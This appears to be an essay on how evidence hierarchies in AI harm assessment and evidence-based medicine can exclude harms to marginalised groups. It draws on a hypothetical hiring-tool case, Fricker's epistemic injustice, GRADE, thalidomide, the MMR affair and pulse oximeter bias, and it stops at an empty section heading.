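# Which Evidence of AI Harm Counts, and Whose Harms It Leaves Out

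## Kinds of evidence about harm, and what it means to rank them

Companies, regulators, courts and researchers use several kinds of evidence to decide whether an AI system has hurt people or is likely to. Developers produce some of it by running benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. Auditors examine systems already in use. Doctors, advisers and journalists describe single events, and people who believe a system has harmed them complain, give interviews or speak at hearings.

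Institutions seldom trust all these kinds of evidence equally. Some adopt an evidence hierarchy, which ranks kinds of evidence by how far to trust them, whatever the question. The best-known one is in medicine, with randomised trials near the top and descriptions of single patients near the bottom. An institution can also apply a ranking without writing it down, as when a company answers a complaint by citing a test score. The dispute over such rankings is about whose harms they leave out, and especially whether they leave out harms to marginalised groups. These are people with less power than others to get a hearing or to shape rules, for example because of poverty, race, disability, migration status or language.

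### One refusal, five kinds of evidence

In an invented case, a bookkeeper whose speech has been slow since a stroke applies for a job she could do well. The employer has applicants record answers to set questions, and a screening tool scores the recordings, partly on fluency. Her answers are right, but the tool gives her a low score and rejects her. Nobody listens to the recording, and she gets a two-line email.

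The tool's developer has a benchmark of 5,000 recorded interviews that experienced recruiters have already graded, and the tool agrees with the recruiters on 92 per cent of them. That figure helps an employer choose between products but shows almost nothing about the bookkeeper. If forty of the 5,000 speakers have a speech impairment and the tool misjudges every one of them, its score falls by less than one percentage point. A disaggregated result, which gives a separate figure for each group of people, would expose the problem if somebody noted which speakers belong to which group. Even then, if the recruiters marked slow speakers down, the tool gets a higher score for doing the same. That is a failure of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures.

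An auditor of a tool that scores applicants' recorded answers might compare the pass rates of disabled and non-disabled applicants, or submit the same answers read once at ordinary speed and once slowly. If the slow recording scored lower, that would be very good evidence that slow speech lowers the score. But an auditor asked to examine only sex and race may approve the tool without mentioning speech.

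The bookkeeper's complaint is testimony, her own account of what happened to her. Neither the developer nor the auditor knows that she asked for a written alternative and got no reply, that this was her fourth such rejection, or that she has now stopped applying. But she does not know her score, or whether fluent speakers with the same answers did better. She might be blaming the tool for a rejection that had some other cause.

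An adviser at a disability charity could turn the bookkeeper's complaint into a case report, a structured description of one person or event with no comparison group. The adviser would get the recording, time the pauses, and compare the score with the answers. The report could then describe a plausible mechanism, but nobody could tell from it how many other people were affected in the same way.

Finally, a researcher talks at length to thirty disabled job-seekers and finds that eleven of them closed the page when it asked them to record themselves. Those eleven never got a score, so they are missing from the auditor's pass rates and probably from the complaints file too. Nobody could have found them by studying the existing data more carefully.

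### Four questions

Arguments about which kind of evidence deserves the most trust tend to conflate four questions: whether the harm occurs, how it comes about, how often it occurs, and whether the AI system caused it.

One well-documented case can establish that a harm occurs. If the developer maintains that the tool cannot penalise slow speech, a single recording may be enough to refute that, however high the tool's average benchmark score. Explaining how the harm comes about requires sequence and detail, so a case report or a long interview is often more useful than a rate. In the interview study, part of the mechanism was outside the model, in a web page that required a recording.

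Testimony alone, however sincere, cannot show how common a harm is. Twelve complaints among a hundred disabled applicants indicate a far more common problem than twelve among a hundred thousand, so calculating a rate requires knowing how many disabled applicants there were. The case for measurement is strongest here, because counting can also reveal harms that appear in nobody's testimony. Each rejected applicant sees only their own rejection email, so only someone who compares thousands of outcomes can discover that disabled applicants get through half as often as others.

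Showing that something caused a harm requires judging what would have happened otherwise. A large sample doesn't guarantee that we can do this, because a gap in pass rates might reflect differences in experience between the groups. A few dozen paired recordings could settle a question that ten thousand application records leave open. Even a single case can provide some evidence of cause if the adviser resubmits the bookkeeper's exact words several times in a faster voice and the score jumps each time.

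Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, a position paper on AI evaluation, also match methods to questions, but they sort the questions by how far an effect reaches. First-order effects are a system's immediate outputs, second-order effects are the longer-term results of people using it, and third-order effects are wider changes in society. Benchmarking covers only first-order effects, such as how often the system gives the most accurate answer or how fast it runs. They assign the question of whether AI assistants improve the quality of work to programme evaluation, which studies results in real settings. They credit benchmarks with driving great technical improvement, but their main complaint is that benchmarks cannot account for what people do with a system's output. The bookkeeper's low score would be a first-order effect, and her decision to stop applying for jobs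 would be a second-order effect. The scheme does not list complaints and case reports. These belong with the user reviews and requests for redress that, according to the paper, many organisations lack the skills to interpret.

Even if the best evidence changes with the question, there is a decent case for using a single ranking for all questions. An office with a thousand complaints and six staff cannot argue each one from first principles, and a fixed ranking is quick and predictable. It also stops a company from picking whichever kind of evidence flatters it. A single ranking works well where one question dominates, such as which of two tools makes fewer errors overall. But it works badly when the developer sends the bookkeeper the 92 per cent figure, because she reported something that happened to her and the figure describes how things go on average for other people.

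### What "qualitative" means

Schwartz and colleagues describe qualitative evidence less dismissively than the common summary of the ranking, "numbers beat stories", which makes such evidence sound careless. They define quantitative measurement in the words of ISO/IEC 24765:2017, an international standard, as "assigning a number or category to an entity" to describe one of its attributes. They define qualitative measurement, without citing the standard, as measurement from descriptive data, which may come from observations, interviews, focus groups or open text boxes in surveys.

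The first definition, in the ISO wording, includes assigning categories to entities, so the researcher takes a quantitative step when she tags eleven of her thirty transcripts "left at the recording page". The line between quantitative and qualitative evidence therefore does not separate careful work from careless work. A qualitative study is systematic when the researcher chooses interviewees by a stated rule, asks about the same matters each time, has a second reader tag the transcripts independently, and looks for accounts that contradict her reading. These steps don't yield a rate for all applicants, but they let another person check the result, which isn't possible with a remembered anecdote or a benchmark whose test items nobody outside the company has seen.

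Institutions sometimes exclude such material because of its form. Kidd and Carel (2016), in *Epistemic Injustice and Illness*, argue that medical decision-making bodies treat ill people's accounts as inadmissible because they are hard to quantify. The article is philosophical, and some of its evidence concerns how doctors listen to patients rather than what committees admit. For example, it cites a 1984 study of 74 consultations in which doctors first interrupted after eighteen seconds on average and only 17 patients finished their opening statement. The term "informational prejudice", which Kidd and Carel take from the philosopher Christopher Hookway, is more useful. It means a prejudiced judgement that some group cannot supply relevant information. One form of it is a refusal to reconsider which types of information count, even when the people whose information is excluded keep asking.

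### Prejudice against the speaker

The philosopher Miranda Fricker gave the best-known account of how prejudice gets into judgements of evidence. *Testimonial Injustice* (Fricker, 2007) defines testimonial injustice as what happens when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than she would otherwise have. One of its examples is from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*. Marge Sherwood suspects, correctly, that Tom Ripley has murdered the man she was about to marry. The dead man's father brushes her off: "there's female intuition, and then there are facts." He seems to be ranking evidence, but he is judging it by the sex of the person offering it.

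Fricker's main example is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Tom Robinson, a black man in 1930s Alabama, is accused of raping a white girl. His lawyer shows that whoever beat the girl led with the left fist, and Robinson's left arm is disabled. The all-white jury convicts him anyway. Fricker insists that the jurors sincerely believe he is guilty, because prejudice has distorted their judgement.

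The police investigating Stephen Lawrence's murder wronged the chief witness by failing to listen to him, and they missed evidence they needed. In 1993 a gang of white youths killed Lawrence, a black teenager, at a London bus stop. The witness, his friend Duwayne Brooks, had also been attacked. Fricker's lecture *Silence and Institutional Prejudice* draws on the official inquiry, which found that officers did not energetically follow up what Brooks told them or use him to search the area, although he knew where the attackers had last been. They mistook his distress for aggression. The senior officer present never tried to find out from him what had happened, so some of the silencing came before he could speak.

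Fricker defines testimonial injustice narrowly. A complaints officer who assumes the bookkeeper is muddled because she has had a stroke does her a testimonial injustice, but one who misreads her file through innocent error or carelessness does not. *Evolving concepts of epistemic injustice* (Fricker, 2017) also reserves the term for sincere misjudgement, so a company that discredits a complaint it knows to be sound has done something different, and possibly worse.

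In one of Fricker's minor examples, which is very close to the subject of evidence rankings, referees at a science journal have a dogmatic prejudice against a certain research method. She counts this as a testimonial injustice to the authors, but an "incidental" one, because the prejudice does not affect them in court or the job market. An injustice is "systematic", in her terms, when it comes from a prejudice, usually about social identity, that affects a person in many parts of life. Calling the injustice incidental seems right for the authors, but less clearly right for the people they study, if those people have no other way to get their experience in front of the journal's readers.

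### Experiences without a shared name

Sometimes a hearer is willing to listen but lacks the concepts needed to understand what the speaker has experienced. Fricker calls this hermeneutical injustice. Romdenh-Romluc (2017), in *Hermeneutical injustice and the problem of authority*, breaks it into three conditions. A person's culture lacks the meanings needed to understand some part of her experience, the lack harms her, and it exists because her social group has had less than its share of the power to make and spread meanings. Someone with an illness that medicine has not yet identified meets the first two conditions but not the third, so on Fricker's account she has suffered bad luck rather than injustice.

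Two of Fricker's examples come from a memoir of the American women's movement. In the late 1960s Wendy Sanford joined a discussion group where women described what people now call postnatal depression. Within forty-five minutes she realised that what she and her husband had taken for her personal failing was partly physiological and partly the effect of isolation. Carmita Wood resigned after eight years at Cornell University because a professor's behaviour had made her ill. When she applied for unemployment benefit, an official asked why she had left. She could not describe what the professor had done, and the office refused her claim. The women who took up her case coined the term "sexual harassment".

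Wood's claim failed when an official had to record it on a form, which makes it a good model for much of what happens to reports of AI harm. Other philosophers dispute whether Wood was confused. Rebecca Mason holds that she understood perfectly well what the professor had done to her and lacked only listeners who shared her understanding. Fricker (2016), in *Epistemic Injustice and The Preservation of Ignorance*, now treats the cases as a range, with Wood at one end and a character from Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love* at the other. He is an educated man who can explain to almost anyone that a fanatic is stalking him, but not to the police, because their form has no category for it. The bookkeeper could be anywhere along this range. She may sense only that something about the recording went against her, or she may know exactly what it was and find that the complaint form offers only "technical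 fault" and "staff conduct".

Romdenh-Romluc raises an objection that matters for anyone designing such a form. If the remedy is for everyone else to adopt the marginalised group's understanding, then the group becomes the authority, and groups can be wrong. Her test case is a small number of American teenagers who say they are vampires and suffer hostility for it. This is a good objection to any rule that reports from marginalised people settle the question, but a much weaker one to a rule that such reports are admitted and then scrutinised like any other evidence.

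Applying Fricker's concepts to AI can make them less precise. Lockwood (2026), in *Equity Bias*, writes that AI systems themselves commit testimonial injustice, for instance when recruitment algorithms rank minority candidates below equally qualified others. In that case, the unfair ranking is the harm. Fricker's concepts are more useful at the next step, when somebody reports the harm and an institution decides how much weight to give the report.

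### A fair rule that some people cannot meet

Suppose the bookkeeper goes to a regulator. The staff believe her, and she has the words to describe the harm. But the regulator opens an investigation only if the complainant supplies figures comparing the tool's pass rates for disabled and non-disabled applicants. The rule applies to everyone and has a reasonable purpose, which is to keep a small office from investigating coincidences. She can't supply the figures because the employer holds the scores, many applicants never disclosed a disability, and those who closed the page left no score.

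Neither of Fricker's concepts quite covers this, because nobody has judged the bookkeeper less credible out of prejudice, and no concept is missing. The closest example in Fricker's lecture is a minimum-height rule for a profession, which discriminates against ethnic groups of shorter average height even if nobody who applies it is prejudiced. Fricker mentions this only briefly, but the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has developed the structural side further. Christman (2012) reports in *Comments on Elizabeth Anderson, "Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions"* that Anderson thinks some credibility deficits call for structural remedies, and that individual virtue in the hearer is then useless or even counterproductive. One source of such deficits is unequal access to the markers of credibility, and a table of pass rates is one such marker.

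Anderson also imagines a court's list of expert witnesses that nobody has updated for years, so the same white men keep testifying. Fricker accepts this as a structural form of testimonial injustice. She separately recognizes "distributive" epistemic injustice, in which people get less than their fair share of goods such as education or expert advice. The bookkeeper's trouble with the regulator could go under either heading, and the choice matters little, but the remedy depends on the cause. Training can help a prejudiced complaints officer, and a new category can help where the form has no suitable box. Neither would fix the problem with the regulator's rule. That would take an exception to the rule or a duty on employers to hand over the figures.

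### Accident and systematic exclusion

Any rule of evidence will turn away some true reports. If the regulator's rule rejected one sound complaint in ten at random, faster decisions might justify the loss. The loss is harder to justify when it falls repeatedly on the same people, because whatever exposes them to the harm also keeps them from producing the evidence that institutions prefer. The bookkeeper's group is too small to noticeably affect an average, and its members have good reasons not to disclose a disability, so the auditor has little to compare. This repeated loss is systematic exclusion. Unlike Fricker's systematic injustice, it does not require prejudice, and it can occur even when every official acts reasonably.

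To test which of the two patterns a ranking produces, researchers would need to find harms that came to light by some other route, sort them by who suffered them, and check which would have counted under the ranking. Putting testimony above statistics would not necessarily help marginalised groups. It might serve them worst of all if the people who complain are mostly those with the time, language and confidence to do so.

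## How medicine ranks evidence, and what the ranking has missed

Medicine is a good place to run such a test because doctors have ranked evidence openly for more than thirty years and can check their conclusions against what later happened to patients. Gordon Guyatt and his colleagues at McMaster University in Canada named evidence-based medicine in the early 1990s. They wanted doctors to rely less on seniority, habit and physiological theory, and more on published studies of whether a treatment works. No doctor can read every study, so the movement ranked types of evidence. Systematic reviews of randomised trials usually come first, followed by single trials, observational studies, case reports and expert opinion.

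### What each step removes

From the late 1950s the American paediatrician Benjamin Spock advised parents, in a manual that sold millions of copies, to put babies to sleep on their fronts. He reasoned that a baby on its back might choke on vomit. This was expert opinion, and readers had no data to check it against. A case report of a baby who died on its front would have recorded an event that others could examine. But it could not have shown that the position caused the death, because where most babies sleep on their fronts, most of those who die in their sleep will be on their fronts even if position makes no difference.

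Observational studies deal with that kind of coincidence by adding a comparison group. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of such studies in which the odds of sudden infant death were 4.46 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs.

A comparison group can still mislead, because people who choose a treatment often differ from people who don't. In observational studies, women who took hormones after the menopause had much less heart disease, but they also tended to be richer and healthier to begin with. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a trial that randomly assigned 16,608 women to hormones or a placebo, reported about 29 per cent more coronary heart disease in the hormone group. Researchers still argue about how much of the contradiction came from confounding, meaning differences between the groups other than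 the treatment, and how much from the age at which women started. Random assignment leaves only chance differences between the groups. Hiding the next assignment from doctors stops them from steering sicker patients into one group, and blinding patients and staff keeps their expectations from influencing the results. A systematic review makes it harder to cite only the trials one likes.

The ranking's founders also had good reason to distrust theory. Doctors in the 1980s knew that irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predicted death, and they had drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. When researchers finally tested two of these drugs against a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo. Individual doctors could hardly have noticed the extra deaths, because heart patients often die anyway. Those deaths are a reason to doubt that ranking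 evidence mainly protects institutions from patients.

### How GRADE works

The best-known modern version of the ranking is GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. More than a hundred organisations, including the World Health Organization, have adopted it, according to *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024), a chapter in the handbook of Cochrane, a publisher of systematic reviews. Reviewers rate all the studies of one outcome together. They normally start randomised trials at "high" certainty and other studies at "low", then adjust the rating.

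| What reviewers consider | When they change the rating |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Down, if badly designed or badly run studies dominate |
| Inconsistency | Down, if results differ widely and nobody can explain why |
| Indirectness | Down, if the people, treatment or outcome studied differ from those in question |
| Imprecision | Down, if there are too few participants or events to pin down the effect |
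| Publication bias | Down, if researchers or companies have probably held results back |
| Large effect | Up one level if the risk more than doubles or halves, and two if it changes more than fivefold |
| Dose and response | Up, if more of the treatment brings more of the effect |
| Opposing confounding | Up, if the likely distortions would have hidden the effect |

The final rating is high, moderate, low or very low. Each reason for downgrading usually lowers the rating by one level, or by two if the problem is very serious. Schünemann and colleagues give the example of compression stockings on long flights. Nine trials give high certainty that the stockings prevent symptomless blood clots, cutting them from about 10 to 1 per 1,000 low-risk travellers. The same review gives only low certainty that the stockings reduce swelling, because the researchers used an unvalidated scale and the people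 scoring it knew who wore stockings.

Publication bias can seriously mislead doctors. Guyatt and colleagues describe 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 with negative or doubtful results, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they were positive. A doctor who read every published trial would have seen 51 trials, 48 of which appeared positive.

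GRADE is more flexible than the pyramid diagrams suggest. It raises the evidence on front sleeping one level, to moderate, without any trial. Every step involves judgement, and BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* accepts that two people could reasonably rate the same evidence differently. But GRADE almost always rates case reports and case series "very low", because they have no untreated group for comparison. Guyatt and colleagues make an exception for harms that practically never happen without the treatment. In a study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, for example, 0.85 per 1,000 suffered a perforated bowel, which can be attributed to the procedure without a control group.

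These ratings measure only how confident reviewers are in an estimated effect. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* reproduces a definition in which high certainty means that reviewers are very confident the true effect is close to the estimate. A single case yields no estimate, so a low rating is correct. But it is a mistake to read "very low certainty" as "probably untrue" or "not worth investigating".

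### The letter that was right

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in the late 1950s. Sellers marketed it in 46 countries under various names and advertised it as completely safe, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*. Doctors also prescribed it for morning sickness. In December 1961, the Australian obstetrician McBride (1961) reported in a letter to *The Lancet*, *Thalidomide and congenital abnormalities*, that almost 20 per cent of babies whose mothers had taken the drug had multiple severe abnormalities. He put the usual rate of congenital abnormalities at about 1.5 per cent and asked whether other readers had seen similar cases.

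Under today's rules, reviewers would rate that letter alone "very low". They would start at low and drop a level because it has no comparison group. The thirteenfold difference would not raise the rating, because Guyatt and colleagues allow a rise for a large effect only where reviewers have not already lowered the rating. The colonoscopy exception comes closer to applying, since the limb defects were extremely rare without the drug. But it requires a well-conducted study, and McBride did not state how many women he had treated.

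Other evidence arrived at almost the same time. According to a history from Sydney University Press, the Hamburg paediatrician Widukind Lenz found that 41 of 46 mothers of affected babies had taken the drug, and he presented this on 18 November. The number of cases also differed by country, with thousands in West Germany, none in East Germany and almost none in the United States. As *The clinical case report* points out, the manufacturer had announced the drug's withdrawal two weeks before McBride's letter appeared, so the usual story that one letter led to the drug's withdrawal is too simple. The drug had harmed some 10,000 children worldwide by the time it left the market, according to *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil*.

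The near-absence of American cases is partly due to another case report. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* describes a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor, Leslie Florence, whose patients developed tingling feet and hands and night cramps after months on thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer handling the drug's application, saw the letter and pressed the American distributor for more data. She was worried about nerve damage, and then about what a drug that caused it might do to a foetus, and the drug never got its licence for general sale.

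People who use thalidomide to argue that case reports can find what trials cannot are claiming too much. The drug harmed one in five exposed babies, so a comparison of a hundred pregnant women would probably have shown the harm, but nobody had run one.

### The paper that was false

In February 1998 *The Lancet* published a paper by Andrew Wakefield and twelve colleagues at the Royal Free Hospital in London. It described twelve children with bowel problems and developmental disorders, most of them autism. For eight of the children, parents or a doctor linked the first signs to the combined vaccine for measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). Wakefield and his colleagues wrote that they had not proved an association, but at the press conference for the paper he called for separate vaccines, and newspapers followed the story for years.

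In England, the share of two-year-olds who had received the MMR vaccine fell from about 92 per cent in the mid-1990s to about 80 per cent in 2003–04. By 2008, measles was again spreading continuously in the country. Meanwhile, Danish researchers followed 537,303 children and found no more autism among the vaccinated than among the unvaccinated. The journalist Brian Deer discovered that a lawyer preparing a case against vaccine manufacturers had been paying Wakefield, and that the published histories did not match the children's medical records. *The Lancet* retracted Wakefield's paper in 2010 and the General Medical Council struck him off the medical register, but many parents still believe the vaccine causes autism.

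### What a careful reader could have seen

The payments and altered histories explain why the MMR paper was so bad, but readers in 1998 did not know about them. An author's character does not help much in judging a paper either. In 1993 an Australian tribunal found that McBride, by then famous, had falsified data in a later paper on birth defects, and he too lost his registration.

The two reports differed in ways that anyone could have checked at the time. Missing and shortened limbs were rare and visible at birth. Autism was more common, and parents often first notice it in a child's second year, when children also get MMR. If 600,000 children are born in a year, nine in ten are vaccinated and one in a thousand is autistic, then 540 autistic children will have had the vaccine. If their parents first notice signs at random times over a year, about twenty will do so in the fortnight after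 the injection by coincidence alone. A clinic known for its interest in the vaccine could collect twelve such families without any deception. Robert Chen and Frank DeStefano, two American vaccine-safety researchers, raised the problem of coincidence in a commentary in the same journal issue as the MMR report.

McBride offered two rough rates. Wakefield's group had none, because families came to the clinic by referral and nobody could say what larger population they represented. Lenz then provided an independent check on thalidomide, and comparisons between countries provided another, because cases appeared only where the drug was sold. An equivalent check on MMR took sixteen months. Brent Taylor and colleagues examined the records of 498 autistic children in north London and nearby districts and found no jump in cases after Britain introduced the vaccine in 1988.

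The parents who spoke about MMR were mostly sincere, and many correctly remembered that the signs followed the injection. Their testimony was good evidence of that timing, but poor evidence that the injection caused the signs. Rating both reports "very low" is fair, but it doesn't show which to pursue first. Drug-safety agencies have since developed separate methods, known as signal detection, for deciding that.

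### Objections to the hierarchy

In 1997 the Yale physicians Alvan Feinstein and Ralph Horwitz published one of the earliest major critiques of evidence-based medicine. They argued that a trial describes the average patient who took part, while a doctor has to treat someone with particular symptoms, a certain severity of illness and perhaps three other diseases. Trial reports often omit such details or fail to separate results by them. Trialists reply, with good reason, that small subgroups can produce spurious results. The investigators in ISIS-2, a trial of 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks, showed this by sorting patients by star sign. Aspirin clearly saved lives overall but appeared slightly harmful to Geminis and Libras. It is therefore sound to distrust results from small groups, but this distrust also means that a real harm to a small group can go unnoticed for years.

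The philosopher John Worrall argued against giving randomisation special status. Patients can differ in countless ways, so any single random split will probably leave the two groups unbalanced in some respect. He accepted that randomisation stops doctors from choosing who gets which treatment, but thought other precautions could do that too. The statistician Stephen Senn has replied that the groups need not match on everything, because the margin of error already allows for how much all their differences together could affect the outcome.

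Worrall's favourite example was ECMO, a machine that puts oxygen into the blood of newborns whose lungs are failing. Doctors believed that about 80 per cent of such babies died on ordinary treatment, and most survived on the machine, so he considered further trials unethical. In the British trial, published in 1996, 54 of 92 babies assigned to ordinary care died, against 30 of 93 assigned to ECMO. He was right that the machine worked, but the death rate under ordinary care was 59 per cent, so comparing ECMO with the old figure would have exaggerated its benefit.

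The philosopher Nancy Cartwright grants that a good trial can show a treatment worked for the people in it, but she asks what justifies expecting the same result elsewhere. She and Jeremy Hardie discuss a nutrition programme that succeeded in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and largely failed in Bangladesh. The programme taught mothers how to feed their children better, but in many Bangladeshi households the husband bought the food and the mother-in-law shared it out. GRADE addresses this kind of problem by letting reviewers lower a rating for indirectness, the subject of *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025). This only partly meets Cartwright's objection, because someone still has to find out who buys and shares out the food.

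Trisha Greenhalgh, a family doctor and professor at Oxford, has focused on how institutions use the ranking. In a 2014 essay, she and two colleagues complained that drug companies had learned to design trials that satisfied the ranking, and that there were now more guidelines than anyone could read. They wanted to repair evidence-based medicine rather than abandon it. A year later, Greenhalgh and others listed ways in which it is biased against patients, including the low rank it gives their experience and its neglect of a "hidden denominator" of people who never seek or obtain care. Researchers can't find those people by improving trial methods, just as they couldn't have found the job-seekers who closed the recording page by analyzing scores.

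### Adding mechanism

A group of philosophers and health researchers proposes a remedy called EBM+. They hold that establishing a cause requires both an association and a mechanism that connects cause and effect, so researchers should look for the parts of the suspected mechanism as systematically as for the association. Greenhalgh, Helm and colleagues (2025), in *Protocol*, plan to apply EBM+ to face masks. A 2023 Cochrane review that used only randomised trials found no clear reduction in respiratory infections from medical masks. A 2024 review led by Greenhalgh added laboratory and behavioural studies and concluded that masks work.

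The protocol lists several reasons why mask trials might miss a benefit. Most measured whether the wearer got infected but not whether other people did, and some failed to distinguish advice to wear a mask from actually wearing one. Physics experiments on filtration avoid these problems, but they cannot show whether people will wear masks properly on a crowded bus, so the plan also includes social research. The protocol describes planned work, and one of the project's leaders is a party to the dispute.

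Mechanisms are easy to invent. Doctors had a convincing one for the heart drugs, and Wakefield had one involving a damaged gut. EBM+ guards against this by requiring both tests of the mechanism and evidence of an association. Applied too strictly, that rule could delay action on a real harm. Researchers did not identify thalidomide's main molecular target until 2010, for example. Supporters of EBM+ can answer that doctors need only good reason to think some mechanism exists, and that the timing of the doses in early pregnancy provided that reason.

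### Who was missing from the trials

Thalidomide also helped to create a gap in the evidence about women. In 1977 the FDA, anxious to protect unborn children, advised companies to keep women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials. It reversed the policy in 1993, the year Congress required government-funded clinical research to include women and minorities. In the meantime doctors often applied men's results to women. In a trial of 22,071 male American doctors, those who took aspirin had 44 per cent fewer heart attacks. Researchers who tested aspirin in 39,876 women reported in 2005 that it did not reduce heart attacks overall, though it did prevent some strokes. The sleeping pill zolpidem had been on the American market for two decades when the FDA halved the recommended dose for women in 2013, because women clear it from the blood more slowly than men do.

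Women made up 56 per cent of participants in the trials of new drugs that the FDA approved in 2020. Black participants made up 8 per cent, well below their share of the American population. A randomised trial can still have too few Black patients to reveal a difference in how they respond.

### The oximeter on the finger

A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through a fingertip and estimates the oxygen in the blood from how much of each gets through. Skin pigment absorbs some of that light. In 1990 Amal Jubran and Martin Tobin reported larger errors in Black than in white patients on ventilators, and in 2005 Philip Bickler and colleagues found that oximeters overestimated oxygen in darker-skinned volunteers when their oxygen levels were low. Neither finding changed ordinary practice much. In August 2020 the anthropologist Amy Moran-Thomas, who had bought an oximeter when her husband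 caught Covid-19, described this neglected research in a magazine essay. The essay helped prompt doctors at the University of Michigan to look at their own records.

Michael Sjoding and his colleagues published the result in December 2020. They paired each oximeter reading with a direct measurement from arterial blood taken within ten minutes. Among the oximeter readings of 92 to 96 per cent, a reassuring range, they counted those where the true figure was below 88. At Michigan this happened in 88 of 749 readings from Black patients (11.7 per cent) and 99 of 2,778 from white patients (3.6 per cent). In a second set of records, from intensive care units at 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0 per cent for Black patients and 6.2 per cent for white patients.

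The study was limited because it used recorded race instead of measured skin colour and included only patients whose doctors had ordered a blood test. But the gap was similar in two large sets of records, and earlier laboratory findings supported it, so coincidence was unlikely.

The fault went undetected because of how manufacturers tested the device. FDA guidance from 2013 allowed a study to have as few as ten healthy volunteers, two of them with dark skin. In January 2025 the agency issued draft guidance proposing at least 150 participants across the range of skin tones. FDA guidance describes what the agency expects but does not bind manufacturers.

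Oximeters show that measurement can reveal harms to marginalised people that testimony cannot, even when the harm comes from a faulty measurement. A patient could feel breathless while her oximeter read 94 per cent, and the reading may have been wrong. But neither she nor her nurse could have discovered that the error was three times as common in Black patients. Researchers found this by measuring again with a better instrument and reporting the results separately by race.

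### Does unfair disbelief need a number?

Since 2025 philosophers and psychiatrists have been arguing about what evidence would show that medicine wrongs patients by disbelieving them. In *Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare*, Nielsen, Nordgaard and Henriksen (2025) object that writers in this field call such injustice "common, possibly pervasive" based on case studies. They found no study of its extent. They add that later authors cite the field's founding papers to support the claim, although the founders had admitted that the evidence was missing. They want an agreed criterion, a validated measure and then large quantitative studies, and they consider interviews a sensible place to start.

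Byrne, Carel and colleagues (2026), in *A reply to "Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare"*, concede that there are few systematic studies. They reject what they see as a hierarchy of evidence imported from drug trials, citing Feinstein and Horwitz among others. This objection is only partly fair. Nielsen and colleagues never ask for randomised trials, and they are right about frequency, because a claim that something is common needs a rate to support it. Byrne and colleagues mention a large Norwegian questionnaire in which reports of epistemic injustice correlate with loneliness and depression, but a correlation does not show how many patients are affected or whether prejudice was the cause.

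The argument about individual cases is more evenly balanced. In the field's founding example, a doctor is stitching a woman after childbirth. She says it really hurts and asks about anaesthetic, and he answers that there is no need because he is nearly finished. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that he may have had one stitch left, in which case an injection would have hurt more. Neither the doctor nor the woman seems to have been asked. Byrne and colleagues reply that a doctor can give a sincere medical reason while actually acting on an unconscious belief that new mothers exaggerate. They are right that a deliberate decision doesn't rule out prejudice, but they haven't shown that there was any. The doctor might also have believed her completely and carried on. *Inaudible and invisible* reports a similar suggestion from the philosopher Wiggleton-Little, that some dismissals of pain reflect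 a lack of motivation to act rather than a lack of belief.

Byrne and colleagues have a stronger example in a complaint about lettuce. Nielsen and colleagues agree with a doctor who gave "when I eat lettuce my elbow hurts" as an example of a remark he can safely ignore. But leafy vegetables can contain a lot of nickel, and eating them can bring on joint pain in people with systemic nickel allergy, who are disproportionately women. Although one rare condition doesn't make every remark relevant, the example shows that a doctor's sense of relevance depends on which illnesses researchers have chosen to study. Checking the doctor for prejudice would not reveal gaps in that research.

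Each side has a point about measurement. Nielsen and colleagues ask who decides that an injustice has occurred, since some published cases rest only on the patient's account and others only on an observer's. Byrne and colleagues accept that not every patient's claim is correct, so they also need a criterion, but they don't provide one. They are right, however, that the field has relevant numbers. Researchers who study stigma ask clinicians, for instance, whether they would attribute chest pain in a person with a mental illness to that illness. If many said they would, that would be evidence of a risk, though not of any particular injustice. Researchers also survey patients. *Discounting seems the most toxic dimension of invalidation in fibromyalgia* uses an eight-item questionnaire on how often people, including medical professionals, discount or fail to understand the patient's illness.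 Neither instrument alone can establish that prejudice caused a particular dismissal.

Færge, Muldtofte and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing epistemic injustice in healthcare*, warn that suffering may become "real" only after somebody turns it into data. Nielsen and colleagues do not go that far, since they doubt only that the injustice is widespread. But the warning applies to anyone who uses their paper as a reason to do nothing. Byrne and colleagues point to Martha's rule, which gives patients and families in England the right to a rapid review when they fear someone is getting worse. The rule followed the avoidable death of thirteen-year-old Martha Mills from sepsis in 2021, and the case for it did not depend on knowing how often clinicians disbelieve parents.

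In *Privilege Under Review*, Hummel (2026) extends the dispute to medical AI. He argues that when staff prefer a system's output to a patient's account, critics must show that prejudice or another recognised form of injustice is at work. Staff may sometimes simply have good evidence that the system is more accurate. But he also thinks that demanding evidence can itself be unjust if it excludes what only patients know. In fibromyalgia, for example, pain persists although standard tests find nothing.

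One of Hummel's examples is NarxCare, an American system that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids from their prescription records. In a study that checked one of its scores against a standard questionnaire, the patients whom the score wrongly flagged were more likely to report disability, poor health and severe pain. Hummel concludes that the case involves epistemic injustice, because the score overrides relevant things that clinicians and patients know.

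## How benchmarks and audits measure harm, and how small groups drop out

NarxCare turns a patient's prescription history into a score, and its designers chose which facts about the patient count. Developers and auditors make the same kind of choice when they test an AI system for harm. They have to turn a vague worry into a number, and a harm can drop out at any stage of that process.

### From a worry to a number

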